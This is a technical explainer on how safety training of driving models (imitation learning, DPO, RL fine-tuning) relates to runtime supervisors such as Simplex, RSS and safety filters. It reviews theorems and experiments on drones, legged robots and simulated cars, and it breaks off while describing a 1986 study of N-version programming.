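# Safety training for driving models and its relation to runtime supervisors

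## Driving models, safety training and runtime supervisors

An automated vehicle has to turn readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, throttle and braking. Early systems split this job among hand-engineered modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Many current systems instead use a driving model (also called a policy), a neural network that takes in sensor data or a description of the scene and outputs a planned path or control commands. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are driving models built on a language model. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* distinguishes three main parts. A vision encoder converts images into numerical features, a language processor handles text such as a navigation instruction, and an action decoder produces either pedal and steering commands or waypoints for a conventional controller to follow.

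Engineers can make a driving model safer with safety training and with a runtime supervisor. Safety training, also called safety alignment or safety fine-tuning, continues the model's training after it has learned to imitate human drivers, and changes its weights so that it chooses dangerous manoeuvres less often. A runtime supervisor is a separate component that checks the model's output while the car drives and can change or replace that output, leaving the weights as they are. Each such change or replacement is called an intervention. Both approaches aim to prevent the same crashes, so a developer who has one will want to know what the other adds. Nobody has settled this, partly because very few studies vary both, and partly because the question has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

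### Learning to drive by imitation

Training usually starts from recordings of human driving. Each record pairs an observation with what the human did next, and training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average mismatch between its prediction and the human's choice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the measure of mismatch depends on the model's output. If the model outputs a path as coordinates, the measure is a distance between the predicted and recorded points. If it outputs actions as discrete tokens, as a language model outputs words, the measure is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the human's action a high probability.

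The recordings contain only situations that the human driver got into. Once the model drives by itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that strays slightly from the centre of its lane, accumulates small deviations and eventually leaves the drivable area. Views from a badly placed car are rare in the recordings, so the model performs worst when it needs to correct the car's position. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use.

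*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a model trained to imitate an expert can perform than the expert. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would visit, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the model's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because an error can occur at any step and lead to unfamiliar situations where the model keeps erring for the rest of the drive. If errors didn't affect later steps, the excess would be only Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the excess could be as much as 10, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't affect later steps. The bound describes the worst case, but on some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

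The same authors showed the effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. They trained a simple controller to steer from the game image and counted falls per lap. Adding more laps of expert driving did not help, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover from the controller's mistakes. In their remedy, DAgger, the controller drives, the expert supplies the correct steering for the situations it reached, and the controller is retrained on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In their analysis, the excess cost grows only in proportion to T if an expert could correct any single error within a few steps.

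So a driving model trained only by imitation may copy humans closely and still be unable to recover. The imitation loss can also miss differences in driving quality. Yang and colleagues point out that two planned paths can be equally far from the recorded one even though one includes needless hard braking and the other is smooth.

### How safety training changes the weights

Preference optimization works from comparisons. For a given scene the developer needs a preferred behaviour w, say waiting behind a cyclist, and a rejected behaviour l, say squeezing past. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised the standard method, DPO, for language models, and driving researchers have since adopted it. Write p(w) and p(l) for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two behaviours, and q(w) and q(l) for the probabilities under a frozen reference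 copy, which is normally the model as imitation left it. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(w) / q(w) ) − log( p(l) / q(l) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. In words, the loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred behaviour, relative to the reference copy, by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. At the start the two copies agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update then makes w more likely and l less likely, and it weighs a pair more heavily the more the model still ranks it the wrong way round. The constant β comes from the problem that DPO solves in disguise, which is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty, β times a measure of distance, for moving away from the reference copy.

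Because the formula contains only a difference, the loss can fall while the preferred behaviour becomes less likely, provided the rejected one loses probability faster. This weakness matters for safety. *Causal Scene Narration with Runtime Safety Supervision for Vision-Language-Action Driving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA model on ranked lists of driving actions and adds a second term to the loss to prevent this.

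Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning uses a score instead of comparisons. The model tries out behaviours, usually in simulation, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes higher-scoring behaviours more likely. The reward typically combines collisions, departures from the road, progress, smoothness and time-to-collision (TTC), which is the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their current speed and course. As in DPO, developers often add a penalty for straying far from a reference model. According to Yang and colleagues, most driving work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several behaviours for the same scene and judges each against the others. When all of them earn about the same reward, as tends to happen in routine traffic, the weights hardly change. The method also cannot reinforce a manoeuvre that the model never tries, and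 after imitation training most models stay close to the behaviour they copied.

Either way, the model learns from particular scenes and alternatives. Its behaviour in kinds of scene that the pairs or trial drives left out depends on how it generalises, which only testing can show.

### The parts of a runtime supervisor

A supervisor needs a check on the current state or the model's proposed action, a rule for deciding which controller drives the car, and a fallback to use in place of the model's action. The best-known arrangement of these parts is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes its aim as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

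Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting routine is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast routine under a timer, let it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter any, and then check that the output is in order, which takes little time. If the fast routine finishes late or fails the check, the slow one sorts the items instead. The whole program is correct whatever the fast routine does, and would still be correct if a human replaced the fast routine.

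Such a check after the fact is not possible in a car, and often nobody can establish whether a steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check something easier, whether the simple controller can still handle the state that the command leads to. The system rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller can't handle, and executes all others, even wrong ones. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller follows the well-understood control laws of the older 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

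In a Simplex car, the driving model is the high-performance controller and a simple fallback is the high-assurance controller. A decision module switches between them, and the fallback takes over when the supervisor rejects the model's plan. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints, and as recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from that state, can keep the system in recoverable states indefinitely. The decision module has to switch before the car leaves the recoverable set, so designers commonly shrink that set by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step. Foo's slides on Sha's article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, illustrate why the switch must come early with the example of a car that tries to stop just before it hits a wall, which is too late to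 prevent the collision.

Control can also return to the driving model once the state is safe and stable again, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which places the architecture around controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The recoverable set is hard to determine. Conditions that engineers work out in advance take almost no computation to check on the road, but they can be so cautious that the supervisor intervenes unnecessarily. Computing recoverability during the drive allows the model more freedom, but the computer may not finish in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this as the main constraint on switching logic.

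Simplex hands the car over entirely to a backup controller. A safety filter only corrects unsafe actions and passes safe ones unchanged. Rule-based post-processing is a hand-written layer that scores, selects or repairs the model's planned paths before the car drives one of them. In all of these designs, the evidence for safety depends on the added parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a human pilot alongside neural networks as a possible primary controller, because the method does not require anyone to verify that controller.

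Simplex does not specify what the check should be on a public road. One possible check is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can rule out every collision. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it. They therefore aimed for a car that never causes a crash. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

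For two cars in one lane, the rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at rate B while the rear car accelerates at rate a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at the gentler rate b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

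Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for the response time ρ and of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the minimum gap is about 34 metres. A response time of one second would raise it to about 56 metres. A time-to-collision (TTC) check would not flag any danger in the same scene, even at a gap of five metres, because two cars at equal speed never meet.

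When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response", braking at rate b or harder after the response time. Hasuo gives a short proof that this prevents a collision. Under the worst-case assumptions, the distance between the cars is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, and the formula keeps it positive at both moments. In Simplex terms, the RSS distance is the check, the proper response is the fallback, and control returns to the driving model if the gap recovers.

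The proof depends on its assumptions. If the front car brakes harder than B, the cars can crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that raising B to cover every case would force the car to treat all traffic ahead as if it were stationary, which would mean a gap of 59 metres in the example above. Perception errors can also give the formula wrong distances and speeds. Each RSS rule covers only one type of scenario, and Hasuo notes that where no rule applies, the system leaves the driving to the main controller.

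When a rule applies and its assumptions hold, the supervisor's guarantee is the same for a reckless driving model as for a careful one. Safety training can then change only how often the supervisor has to step in, which still matters because proper responses can be harsh on passengers. When no rule applies, or perception fails, the model's own training may be the only protection. How much training adds to a supervised car therefore depends on what share of crashes happen in each kind of situation, which can't be determined from theorems about the supervisor.

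### How researchers measure safety

Crashes on real roads would be the most direct measure of safety, but fatal crashes are too rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, a developer would need more than 30 million miles to show that a car matches that rate, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Any change to the planning software restarts the count. Comparing safety training with a runtime supervisor would mean testing four versions of the car, one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone, so researchers use simulation.

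Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator may accurately predict one driving model's crash rate and still be wrong about another's, because the second model may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not represent. The problem matters particularly for this comparison because safety training changes the driving model, so a simulator that was accurate before training may not be accurate after it.

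Tests also differ in whether they are closed-loop or open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next, as they would on a road. In an open-loop test, the model responds to fixed recordings, so its errors cannot build up and it never has to recover from them.

CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, runs closed-loop tests along set routes. As Li and colleagues define its scores, route completion is the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers, the infraction score starts at 1.0 and falls with each offence, and the driving score is the product of the two. A car that finishes 80% of a route with an infraction score of 0.5 gets a driving score of 40. A car that commits no offence but gets stuck after 40% of the route gets the same score. The infraction score alone can also mislead, because a car that covers less of the route has fewer chances to commit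 an offence. A supervisor that often stops the car can therefore raise the infraction score without making any given kilometre safer.

nuPlan is a planning benchmark built on recorded city traffic. Its closed-loop score combines progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and a serious failure such as an at-fault collision can reduce the whole score to zero. The test comes in two versions. With non-reactive traffic, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. With reactive traffic, other vehicles follow a simple rule and slow down for a car in front of them. The difference matters for supervisors, because a replayed vehicle will not respond when the supervised car brakes at a point where the human driver did not.

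NAVSIM, another benchmark on recorded data, reports the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which combines measures of collisions, staying within the drivable area, progress, comfort and time-to-collision. The model plans once, and the simulator plays the plan out for a few seconds without the rest of the scene reacting, so Yang and colleagues class it as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures. NAVSIM can test a layer that chooses among candidate paths, but not a supervisor that takes over and later hands the car back. Yang and colleagues also caution that developers often use PDMS itself as the reward in RL fine-tuning, so a higher score afterwards is partly a result of training on the test metric. They add that the scores of recent models are so close that small differences are hard to interpret.

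### What it means for one layer to affect the other

Let S(t,r) be the result on some measure, where t is 1 for a model with safety training and 0 for the same model without it, and r is 1 with a supervisor and 0 without. The supervisor adds S(1,1) − S(1,0) to the trained model and S(0,1) − S(0,0) to the untrained one. The interaction is the difference between these two gains:

[S(1,1) − S(1,0)] − [S(0,1) − S(0,0)]

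The interaction has the same value whether training or the supervisor is treated as the added layer. If a higher S means a safer car, a negative interaction means that each layer contributes less to safety when the other is present.

Three claims about the layers sound alike and need separate evidence:

- Each layer adds something. S(1,1) is better than both S(1,0) and S(0,1).
- Each layer adds less when the other is present. The interaction is negative.
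- One layer can replace the other. S(1,1) is no better than S(1,0), so that the trained model could do without the supervisor, or no better than S(0,1), so that the supervised car could do without the training.

A layer can add much less alongside the other layer than it would on its own and still be well worth having, so diminishing returns do not imply that either layer is dispensable. All three claims involve S(1,1), so an experiment on one layer alone cannot establish any of them.

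A hypothetical example shows a further difficulty. Suppose a car crashes 10 times per million kilometres. Safety training alone reduces this to 5, and a supervisor alone reduces it to 4. Suppose also that the layers work independently, meaning the supervisor stops the same share of crashes whether or not the model has had the training. With both, the car crashes twice per million kilometres.

| | Crashes without supervisor | Crashes with supervisor | Crashes the supervisor prevents | Share it prevents |
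|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| With safety training | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |

The supervisor prevents half as many crashes for the model with safety training as for the model without it, but the same share of each model's crashes. The interaction between training and the supervisor is therefore 3 when measured in crashes, where a positive number is unfavourable, and zero when measured as a share. The right scale depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether the supervisor justifies its cost needs the number of crashes it prevents, while an engineer who wants to know whether training and the supervisor miss the same situations needs the share.

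A fall in the number of crashes the supervisor prevents is therefore weak evidence that the layers overlap. In this example the number had to fall, because the supervisor prevented 6 crashes for the untrained model and the trained model had only 5 to prevent. It would be better evidence of overlap if the car with both layers crashed 3 times, since the supervisor would then be preventing only 40% of the crashes that remained after training. One would expect this if the trained model and its supervisor had a shared blind spot, a kind of dangerous situation that both miss. If the car with both layers crashed 4 times, training would add nothing to the supervised car.

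Benchmark scores raise the same problem, because they have a ceiling. If a model already scores 90 out of 100, a supervisor can add at most 10 points, even if it catches very different failures from those that training prevents. Random variation also makes the interaction harder to detect. The interaction combines four results, so if each has the same standard error and the runs are independent, its standard error is twice that of a single result. A study with enough runs to detect the gain from either layer may still have too few to tell whether the gains overlap.

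## Mathematical results on training a policy under a safety filter

Under ideal conditions, a policy that runs behind a safety filter needs no safety training of its own. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved this for policies that learn by reinforcement learning. According to the theorem, a good enough filter does not reduce performance in the long run, although researchers often assume that it does because it takes options away from the policy. The theorem's conditions are hard to meet on a public road, however, and nearly all the experiments on the subject used drones, legged robots or simple simulated robots instead of cars.

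### The theorem

The setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s and the policy chooses an action a. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the policy receives a reward. The policy's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Oh and colleagues add a failure set of states that must never occur, such as collisions. They require the probability of ever entering this set to be zero, whereas much of the work on safe RL only limits the expected cost of failures.

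As in the Simplex architecture, the filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable. The theorem therefore uses Ω*, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. For example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it cannot steer around the obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s² at most. Ω* here contains the states in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the maximum deceleration. Unlike the recoverable set in Simplex, Ω* does not depend on a particular fallback controller.

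An action is safe in a given state if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. In the example, it would let the car race towards the obstacle, then apply full braking at the last possible moment.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action a, the filter executes φ(s,a), and the policy learns from the state and reward that follow. The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter. For this filtered decision process they prove three things, provided that every training run starts inside Ω*:

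- **No violations.** The system stays in Ω* during training and afterwards, however bad the policy is.
- **Convergence.** An RL algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy could earn in the original process.

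The proof of the first claim is an induction: the system starts in Ω*, and each filtered action keeps it there. Convergence follows because the filtered process is itself a decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply to it. For optimality, the proof uses the Bellman equation, which the best achievable return V(s) from each state must satisfy:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

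Here r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. For the best safe policy in the original process, the maximum runs over only the safe actions. In the filtered process, it runs over all actions, with φ(s,a) in place of a. A perfect filter outputs only safe actions and passes each safe action unchanged, so the values of φ(s,a) are exactly the safe actions. The two equations are therefore the same and have only one solution, so the best returns are equal.

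### What the theorem implies for safety training

With a perfect filter, there are no violations whether or not the policy has had safety training, so S(1,1) equals S(0,1). Safety training cannot raise the best achievable return either. This is the clearest case in which a filter can replace safety training.

The three claims cover different policies. Any policy behind a perfect filter is free of violations, even one trained only to imitate human drivers. The optimality result applies only to a policy with close to the best return in the filtered process, which in practice means training it by reward with the filter active. A driving model trained by imitation, or by preference optimization on recorded scenes, and given a filter afterwards would be safe but might drive badly.

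The theorem also does not support removing the filter later. Only the executed action affects the return, so a policy can be optimal in the filtered process while proposing an unsafe action at every step. The convergence result only preserves guarantees that an algorithm already has, such as those for Q-learning with a finite table of states and actions, and it does not cover the speed of learning.

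### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety constraints. Their robot is called Car, but it is a small platform with two driven wheels on an open floor. In the Goal task it drives to a fixed point inside a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the walls.

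The robot has 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other, too many to calculate Ω* exactly. The researchers instead trained a fallback controller and a neural network that estimates how safe a state is, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the robot can come to a safe stop.

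Each method produced five policies, trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Policies with the rollout-based filter had no violations. Those with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than policies trained without a filter, whether by standard RL that ends an attempt at each violation or by constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations. The filtered policies earned about the same return as standard RL on Goal, and those with the rollout-based filter earned the highest return on Circle.

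These results fit the theorem, but the conditions were favourable. The figure of zero covers only the training of the task policy, and the filter's own networks had first needed two million training steps. The obstacles did not move, so a stopped robot was safe, but a car stopped on a motorway is not always safe. The study also did not test a safety-trained policy with the filter, so it does not measure what safety training would have added.

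### The assumptions in traffic

A perfect filter needs the true state, but a car has only estimates from its sensors. A child behind a parked van is part of the state but doesn't appear in any sensor reading. A filter that assumed someone was about to step out of every hidden area would block many safe actions. Noisy state estimates can be a reason not to use a runtime filter at all, as they were in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs.

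Engineers also have to compute the safe set. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) uses five for each car (two for position, and one each for heading, speed and steering angle), so two cars already need ten. For larger problems, engineers can either approximate Ω* with a neural network and give up the guarantee, or use a smaller set that they can check, such as the states from which all the cars can brake to a stop without colliding.

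The theorem also assumes that the dynamics never change. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 4 m/s² in the example above, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A filter that still assumes 8 m/s² will start braking 25 metres from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at about 14 m/s. Including the road's grip in the state would solve this only if the car could measure it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) faced a version of this problem with a real drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Their model's largest error was 0.127, but because of outliers they designed the filter for errors only up to 0.052, so the guarantee did not cover larger errors.

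Other road users are the main difficulty in applying the theorem to driving. The theorem treats them as part of the environment, and an action counts as safe only if all its possible consequences are safe. If other drivers might do anything, Ω* could be empty in dense traffic. A designer must therefore assume limits on what others will do, as in RSS, and the guarantee depends on those assumptions being correct. People may also change how they behave around automated cars as they get used to them, which would change the dynamics over time.

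### Over-cautious and leaky filters

Real filters therefore err in one direction or the other, often both. An over-cautious filter blocks some safe actions. If it keeps the car within a smaller set of states where a permitted action always exists, there are still no violations, and training still converges. The policy loses some return, because it can only be the best among those the filter permits. For example, a filter that assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a dry road makes the car start braking at 50 metres when 25 would be enough.

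Excessive caution can cause crashes. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two supervisors for a simulated car that follows a hand-written driving rule. One supervisor was based on worst-case assumptions about surrounding traffic. The other used RL to account for the driving rule's own ability to avoid collisions. Per 1,000 km of testing, the worst-case supervisor intervened 96 times and braked hard 96 times, while the adaptive one intervened 51 times and braked hard 4 times. The worst-case supervisor also had more collisions (8.2 against 6.0), mainly because it ruled out lane changes that could have helped avoid them.

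A leaky filter lets some unsafe actions through, so violations can occur. The algorithm may still converge, but to a policy that is optimal under the leaky filter. If the reward counts only progress, training can even push the policy towards the unsafe actions that the filter misses, because an unsafe shortcut may earn more reward than any safe action. Safety training then becomes useful again, since a penalty for collisions and near-collisions makes the shortcut less rewarding. Oh and colleagues do not prove this, but it follows from how the policy learns.

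Xu and colleagues compared safety filters for simulated cars on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection in Aachen, Germany. Several were control barrier function (CBF) filters, which limit how fast a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest car, may shrink. Five filters checked only the next step. Sometimes they detected danger too late for any braking or steering within the car's physical limits to meet the filter's condition. Cars with these five filters had between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.39 without a filter, and every such collision followed a step at which the filter's condition had no solution. Six other filters checked whether the cars could still brake safely to a standstill, and cars with those filters had no collisions.

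### Chattering and training with the filter in the loop

A filter that works correctly can still worsen performance if the policy trained without it. The policy moves the car towards a limit, the filter corrects the action, and the cycle repeats at the next step. Engineers call the resulting jerky motion chattering.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried three changes to training that might prevent it. In action filtering, the filter corrects the policy's actions during training as well as in use. A correction penalty subtracts α times the squared size of each correction from the reward. With safe resets, each training run starts from a state that the filter can keep safe. Their filter simulates the drone's motion over the next 20 steps and looks for the smallest correction that keeps the drone within limits on position, speed and tilt.

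In simulation, a small Crazyflie drone had to fly a figure of eight whose outer edges lay slightly outside the permitted area, so following the path closely conflicted with safety. The table gives averages over five training runs and 100 starting points. The maximum return is 250, and a higher chattering score means more abrupt changes in the motor commands.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Chattering with filter | Training steps with a violation |
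|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

All three changes together gave the best return with the filter and almost eliminated constraint violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the researchers had deliberately softened the constraints. Policies trained with action filtering and safe resets reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than policies with standard training. However, each training step took about five times as long to compute with all three changes.

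The rows without a filter in training compare policies trained with and without a penalty for violations, a simple form of safety training, though the researchers did not emphasise this comparison. Adding the filter afterwards lowered the return of the policy trained without a penalty by 22 points, but lowered the returns of the other two by only 12 and 8. No drone violated a constraint while the filter was on, so safety training did not make the filtered drones any safer, but it did reduce the return lost by adding the filter. The differences are small next to the spread between flights, which was about 15 points.

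The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each of five policies trained in simulation. With the filter on, the policy without a penalty had a return of 264 out of 375, and the policy with all three changes and α = 1 had a return of 316. The chattering score fell from 237 to 200, and to 154 with α = 10. But the policy trained without a filter and with a violation penalty of 1 did nearly as well, with a return of 312 and a chattering score of 144.

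### Dependence on the filter

With α = 1, the average return fell from 214 to 31 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. With α = 0.1, it fell to 11. They warn that a policy can come to depend on its filter in this way. A heavier penalty protected the average return, but every policy violated constraints without the filter, and the researchers advise against removing it even after training with a correction penalty.

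*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) attributes the dependence to "action aliasing", in which the filter maps different unsafe actions to the same safe one. This happens because many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the highest safe acceleration at some moment is 1 m/s². Whether the policy proposes 2 or 5, the filter executes 1, and the next state and the reward are the same. The policy gets no signal that 2 was closer to being safe than 5, or that it should have proposed 1. Some developers instead build the filter into the policy and train through it, but the training signal vanishes there too, because a small change in the unsafe proposal doesn't change the executed action. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the signal.

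Yang, Werner and colleagues measured how much the penalty matters by simulating a point-shaped robot that crossed a flat area with obstacles to reach a goal. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts. Policies trained with the filter alone succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, below the 51.4% of a policy that had never had a filter or a safety reward. When training combined the filter with a safety reward that penalized corrections, success was 99.0% with the filter on and 92.7% with it off. Training with the safety reward alone gave 91.9% without a filter, so nearly all the safety that the policy kept when the filter was off came from the reward. Training with the filter made more of a difference when the robot's movements were noisy, with 91.7% success without the filter after combined training and 87.6% after training with the reward alone.

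These studies all used RL, while most driving models begin with imitation. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to imitate an expert controller that had a map of the maze. They varied whether the filter was present in training and in flight. The table shows how many flights out of 108 reached the goal.

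| Training examples | Filter in training and flight | Filter in training only | Filter in flight only | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Drones trained with the filter always did worse when they flew without it. For drones trained without the filter, adding it in flight hurt performance with the smallest training set but not with the larger ones. In one case the filter reduced the drone's acceleration to zero at a bend. The drone stopped, so its sensor readings stayed the same and it kept proposing the same blocked action. This is a stationary version of chattering, and a driving model behind a supervisor could get stuck in the same way. The test provides little evidence about safety, because drones touched a wall in only six of the flights in the table. In all six, the drone had trained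 with the filter and flew without it.

### Policies that learn to work with their filter

Oh and colleagues' theorem covers a single decision-maker. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to two opponents. If both have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The result assumes that both sides commit to safe manoeuvres, and it does not cover imperfect filters.

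The researchers tested the idea with four-legged robots playing a game in which they try to cross each other's touchdown line and lose immediately if they fall, leave the field or cause a collision. The filter was a neural network trained against a worst-case opponent. One group of policies learned the game with the filter in place. Four others trained without it, using standard forms of safety training such as penalties or budgets for violations, and were then tested both with and without the filter.

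When both robots had the same task, the policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. Adding the filter to the four policies trained without it raised their share of games without a violation from between 65% and 84% to between 84% and 92%, but they still won only 40% to 54%. In a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter lowered the win rate of three of the four, with the largest fall from 68% to 46%. According to Wu and colleagues, policies that train with the filter do better because they learn tactics that work with the filter and avoid needless corrections, while the others keep proposing actions that it blocks.

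With a perfect filter, all of these policies would have avoided violations in every game. In the attack game, the policies trained with the filter avoided violations in 88% of games, while the filtered versions of the other four did so in only 69% to 77%. So when a filter is imperfect, safety also depends on the policy it supervises. In this game, training with the filter helped more than separate safety training did.

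### Removing the filter from a driving policy

Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test with cars. They fine-tuned ten policies that collided often in simulation, with the filter active and a penalty for each correction, then tested them without the filter. Collisions, which include touching a lane boundary, fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. Fine-tuning without a filter, using a reward based on time-to-collision, reduced them only to 0.59. A reward based on the filter's safety margin worked about as well as the filter, but the cars collided about once per kilometre during training. Every fine-tuning run with a filter also used the correction penalty, so the study does not separate their effects. The results from the point-shaped robot suggest that the penalty was essential.

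A rate of 0.04 still means one collision every 25 kilometres, so these policies are far from ready to drive unfiltered. With the filter on, they had no collisions even before fine-tuning. As the theorem would suggest, extra training could not make the filtered cars any safer, but it did make the filter intervene less often. The filter changed 6.1% of actions after fine-tuning, down from 13.7%, and cars fell back on emergency braking less than a tenth as often.

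The guarantee assumes that all the cars cooperate and share their positions and planned routes without delay, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Ordinary traffic does not meet these conditions. Xu and colleagues also used their filtered policies to replace 1,264 human drivers recorded at the roundabout. There were no collisions over 115 kilometres, and the median journey took 14% less time. The policies saved much of this time by entering the roundabout in front of cars that had the right of way. The human drivers usually gave way to a car less than 3.9 seconds from the merging point, while the policies gave way only when it was less than 1.4 seconds away. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it allowed every entry it could certify as safe, even if the other car then had to brake. Training by reward under a permissive filter encourages a policy to use all the room the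 filter allows, which leaves less margin if the filter is wrong about the other driver.

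## Arguments from reliability: do the two layers fail together?

Supervisors miss some dangers, so the safety of a supervised car depends on how often the model and the supervisor fail at the same time. A common method of estimating this is to multiply their failure rates. Suppose a driving model gets into a situation that would end in a crash once every 10,000 km, and its supervisor fails to prevent 1 in 100 of these crashes. The car should then crash once every million kilometres. The method is attractive because it reduces testing. An engineer would see about ten of the model's failures in 100,000 km of driving, but would need about 10 million km to see ten crashes of the supervised car.

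In general, the probability of a joint failure is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(supervisor fails, given that the model has failed)

The shortcut replaces the last factor with a failure rate measured elsewhere, such as on a standard set of test scenes or with an earlier version of the model. This is valid if the two layers fail independently, meaning that a failure of the model doesn't change the probability that the supervisor fails. Engineers who build redundant software have studied this assumption since the 1980s.

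### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several people write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority's answer. Its advocates assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

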